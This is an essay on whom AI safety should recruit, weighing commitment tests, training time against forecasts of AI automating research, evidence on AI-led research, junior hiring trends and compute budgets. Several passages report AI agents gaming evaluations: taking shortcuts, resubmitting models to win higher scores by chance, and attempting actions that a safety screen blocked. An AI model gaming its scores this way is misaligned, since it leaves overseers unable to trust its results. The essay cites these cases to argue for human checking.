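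A sacrifice is a good test of commitment only if it costs everyone about the same. Suppose a committed applicant would give up $30,000 for a place, while someone who only wants the prestige would give up $10,000. An unpaid trial that costs each of them $20,000 in lost wages would keep the committed applicant and deter the other. But if the committed applicant is a parent who has to pay for childcare, the trial might cost them $40,000, and they would drop out. The prestige-seeker could still get in if they live with wealthy parents and have no job to leave, because the trial might cost them only $5,000.

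Selecting recruits by how much they sacrifice excludes people with children, debts, sick relatives or no savings. It also excludes many people from poorer countries, who may be unable to go a few months without pay.

Stipends reduce this problem. If MATS stopped paying fellows, it might still attract people like the 30% of alumni who said they would have come without a stipend, but it would lose many others, some just as committed.

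Persistence is also a doubtful test. People who reapplied to MATS did better than first-time applicants, but mostly in the early stages, and the gap was substantially narrower among those who reached the final stage. Some may simply have learned how to fill in the form. A reference from an AI safety organisation also helped applicants get in, but after accounting for the rest of the application, it did little to predict how well they would do.

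A fairer test would be a conversation, without AI help, in which applicants explain why advanced AI might be dangerous, what they find unconvincing about the argument, and what they would do if a lab offered them a job unrelated to safety. This takes an interviewer's time, but the applicant spends only an hour on it. The test matters most for people who will choose their own research or advise others.

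How strictly to filter recruits for commitment also depends on how much time is left. One reader of *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* defended such filters but conceded that if AI systems will soon be improving themselves, it may be right to recruit quickly even if that does lasting damage to the community. The reader still wanted people to make that choice consciously.

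## Whether recruits can become useful before AI does their work

Whom AI safety should recruit depends partly on how long each kind of recruit takes to become useful, and on how long employers will still need people for that kind of work. If training takes *t* years and employers need people for another *H* years, a recruit has

max(0, *H* − *t*)

useful years. An invented example compares a newcomer who needs a five-year doctorate, one who needs a year and a half for a course, a fellowship and a job search, and an experienced operator who needs three months to learn about AI safety.

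| Recruit | Training | Useful years if *H* = 4 | Useful years if *H* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student | 5 years | 0 | 10 |
| Fellow | 1.5 years | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Operator | 3 months | 3.75 | 14.75 |

Under the four-year forecast, the doctoral student finishes a year too late to do any useful work. Under the 15-year forecast, the doctoral student has 3.5 fewer useful years than the fellow, so the doctorate is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 35% more productive. Someone who thinks the two forecasts are equally likely would expect 5 useful years from the doctoral student and 8 from the fellow, so the doctorate would have to make the person at least 60% more productive to be worthwhile.

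The example is simplified. An operator with more useful years doesn't necessarily do more good than a researcher with fewer. Doctoral students often do useful research before they graduate, and they can leave early if AI advances faster than they expected. AI will probably take over the three jobs at different times, and each of them gradually. A year of safety work before a dangerous system exists may also be worth several years of it afterwards.

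### How much research AI already does

Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) adds that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research, but none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Extending the two figures in a straight line to 100% in about November 2027 would be a poor forecast, because AI probably took over the easiest work first. Anthropic also made the estimate itself, two months before it sold shares to the public.

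Anthropic's figures for code are higher. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its main codebase in May, according to *When AI builds itself*. In September, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code, according to an October securities filing cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

But writing more code doesn't speed up research by the same amount. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Yet in August the company did not believe AI had even doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

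These figures can all be roughly right. Suppose that writing code takes up half of a project and AI makes it eight times faster. The project then takes

1/2 + 1/2 × 1/8 = 9/16

of the original time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the code took no time at all, the project would only go twice as fast. The other half of the work, which includes deciding what to build and checking it, then takes up most of the time. Anthropic has already found that its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

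OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. A fellow who began 18 months of training in December 2026 would start work three months after that date. However, the automated researcher is meant to work under human supervision, so OpenAI would still need supervisors.

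Models are also getting better at deciding what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked various models to suggest a next step. Another model, which could see how each session turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. So AI can often improve on a researcher's bad decisions but is still much worse than a researcher at their best.

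### Agents that do safety research

AI agents have done best on safety problems where a test can score the results. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, which resembles people supervising an AI system smarter than they are. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

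When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a larger model that Anthropic had released, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also looked for shortcuts. On one set of math problems, for example, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) compared AI agents with 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. They asked the researchers for ways to reduce known faults, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear. For all seven faults that drew ideas from the researchers, the agents found a method that scored higher than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

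The comparison favours the agents, because each researcher submitted an idea without being able to test and improve it, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods and kept the best. But the agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own, which is more worrying for recruiters. Juniors who lose the job of running experiments can't assume that employers will pay them to suggest experiments instead.

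People still chose the faults and the tests, and agents seem to be much worse at that. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, asked an agent to design benchmarks (standard tests) that AI models would find hard. When the agent worked alone, another model, Claude Opus 5, scored 98 out of 100 on the benchmark it designed, so the test was almost useless for finding weaknesses. People chose the topic for some benchmarks, such as whether an author's reply answers a reviewer's criticism. On that topic, Claude scored 83 when the agent had a one-sentence instruction, and 66 when the agent had detailed instructions and a selection of sources. On a second topic, detailed help lowered the score only from 91 to 84.

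Each benchmark had just ten tasks, and the 98 came from a single run on a topic the agent chose. The finding also supports what one of the researchers had previously argued, that people and AI should improve AI together. Li and colleagues expect agents to need less help as models improve. For now, their result fits Wen and colleagues' view that the main shortage in alignment research is moving from people who propose and test ideas to people who can design good tests.

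### What has happened to junior jobs elsewhere

Employers outside AI safety already seem to be hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI can do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people, and little from layoffs.

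AI may not have caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. Some of the trends also began before generative AI.

Chandar and Klein Teeselink's *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (2026) found a more encouraging pattern in 41 countries. Juniors became a smaller share of the workforce at companies that adopted AI, but mainly because those companies added senior jobs. Over five years, senior jobs rose 6.7% and junior jobs fell 3%, according to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026).

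Neither study covers AI safety in particular. If the pattern continues, able graduates may become easier for safety organisations to recruit, because other employers will want fewer of them. Experienced people may become more expensive to hire.

### Recruiting for four years or for fifteen

None of this shows whether four years or fifteen is the better forecast, and the answer probably differs by job. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that existing evidence is not enough to forecast how automated AI research will develop. Even an extremely fast acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Recruiters therefore need to consider how each choice would turn out under both forecasts.

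Experienced people are the best choice under the four-year forecast because they can start soonest. They are also useful under the 15-year forecast, but an employer that hires only them relies on others to train people. AI safety organisations now take many of their senior engineers from industry. If industry hires fewer juniors for the next decade, there will be fewer seniors to recruit afterwards. Experience can also lose its value quickly, as many mathematicians now fear.

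Another option is to recruit people who can direct and check AI systems. Both skills are useful under either forecast, but checking is probably the safer one to specialise in. AI is already learning to choose its own next steps, whereas a company has good reason not to let an AI system be the only judge of its own work. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. They also cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers are more dangerous on questions where people can't easily recognise a mistake. At Anthropic, agents tried to take more than a billion actions in August, and an automatic screen blocked one in 47,000 of them, according to Reuters. Someone should find out what the agents were trying to do in those more than 21,000 blocked actions.

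People need to know a subject well to direct or check work on it. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, users made most of the decisions about what to do, and the more they knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. A fellowship could help juniors gain this knowledge by having them design tests and check agents' results for cheating, instead of running experiments an agent could run for $4 an hour.

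Some people who train generalists expect AI to automate safety research sooner than most other work, which would be a reason to recruit organisers, managers and advocates. Employers told MATS Research that they too expected people skills to become more important within two to five years. A minister's adviser may prefer to talk to someone they know, even if an AI could write a better memo.

But an advocate who needs three years to win an adviser's trust has only one useful year under the four-year forecast, and an election could cut that year short. The case for recruiting former officials and others who already have the relationships they need is therefore stronger under that forecast. Under the 15-year forecast, a capable junior has time to build those relationships.

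The case for continuing to train juniors depends on the chance that short forecasts are wrong. In the invented example, the fellow has 1.25 fewer useful years than the operator under both forecasts, which is a third of the operator's useful time in the short case but only about 8% in the long one. The larger loss is mentors' time. If AI will do the work in four years, a senior researcher who spends a year teaching gives up a quarter of the time left. But if AI takes fifteen years, a field that stopped training people now would run short of mentors long before then.

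A reasonable compromise is for funders to keep supporting short programmes and be much more selective about doctorates. They could still fund a doctoral student who will do useful safety research from the first year, but paying for five years of preparation is harder to justify when AI may be doing the job by the end of it.

### Computing power as a substitute for staff

If AI agents can do research, a donor can pay for some of it without finding more researchers. Suppose a team has $1 million it can't spend because its mentors have no time for more junior researchers. Wen and colleagues paid about $22 for each hour an agent worked, including computing, so $1 million would buy about 45,000 hours. But if an expert has to spend one hour checking every 20 hours of agents' work, the team would need about 2,300 hours of checking, which is more than a year of full-time work for one person. The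 team could use the money, but it would still have to find someone who can judge research.

In mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of AI models a day, at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. MATS's computing budget for each fellow is $8,000 a month, or about $380 per working day, and must also cover experiments. The Cape Town fellowship budgeted roughly $410 for each fellow, which would buy less than 19 hours of an agent's work at $22 an hour. Unless funders increase such budgets, AI could widen the gap between recruits at well-funded organisations and equally able people elsewhere.

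An outside group is still mostly short of money, since it can rent computers and pay to use released models. Inside a lab, safety teams have to compete with everyone else for computing power. Reuters reported that in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and 12% of the computing power it used for research done by AI itself. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work.

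AI labs quickly find other uses for spare computing power. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons in August, the computing power used for that model fell by 59% in a week, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Hiring another safety researcher at a lab may therefore achieve little unless the lab also gives the safety team more computing power.

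In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking how much of AI companies' research spending goes to capital, such as computers, and whether automation speeds up safety work as much as work on making AI more capable. If the companies published both figures, funders could better judge whether to spend their next million dollars on people or computing power.
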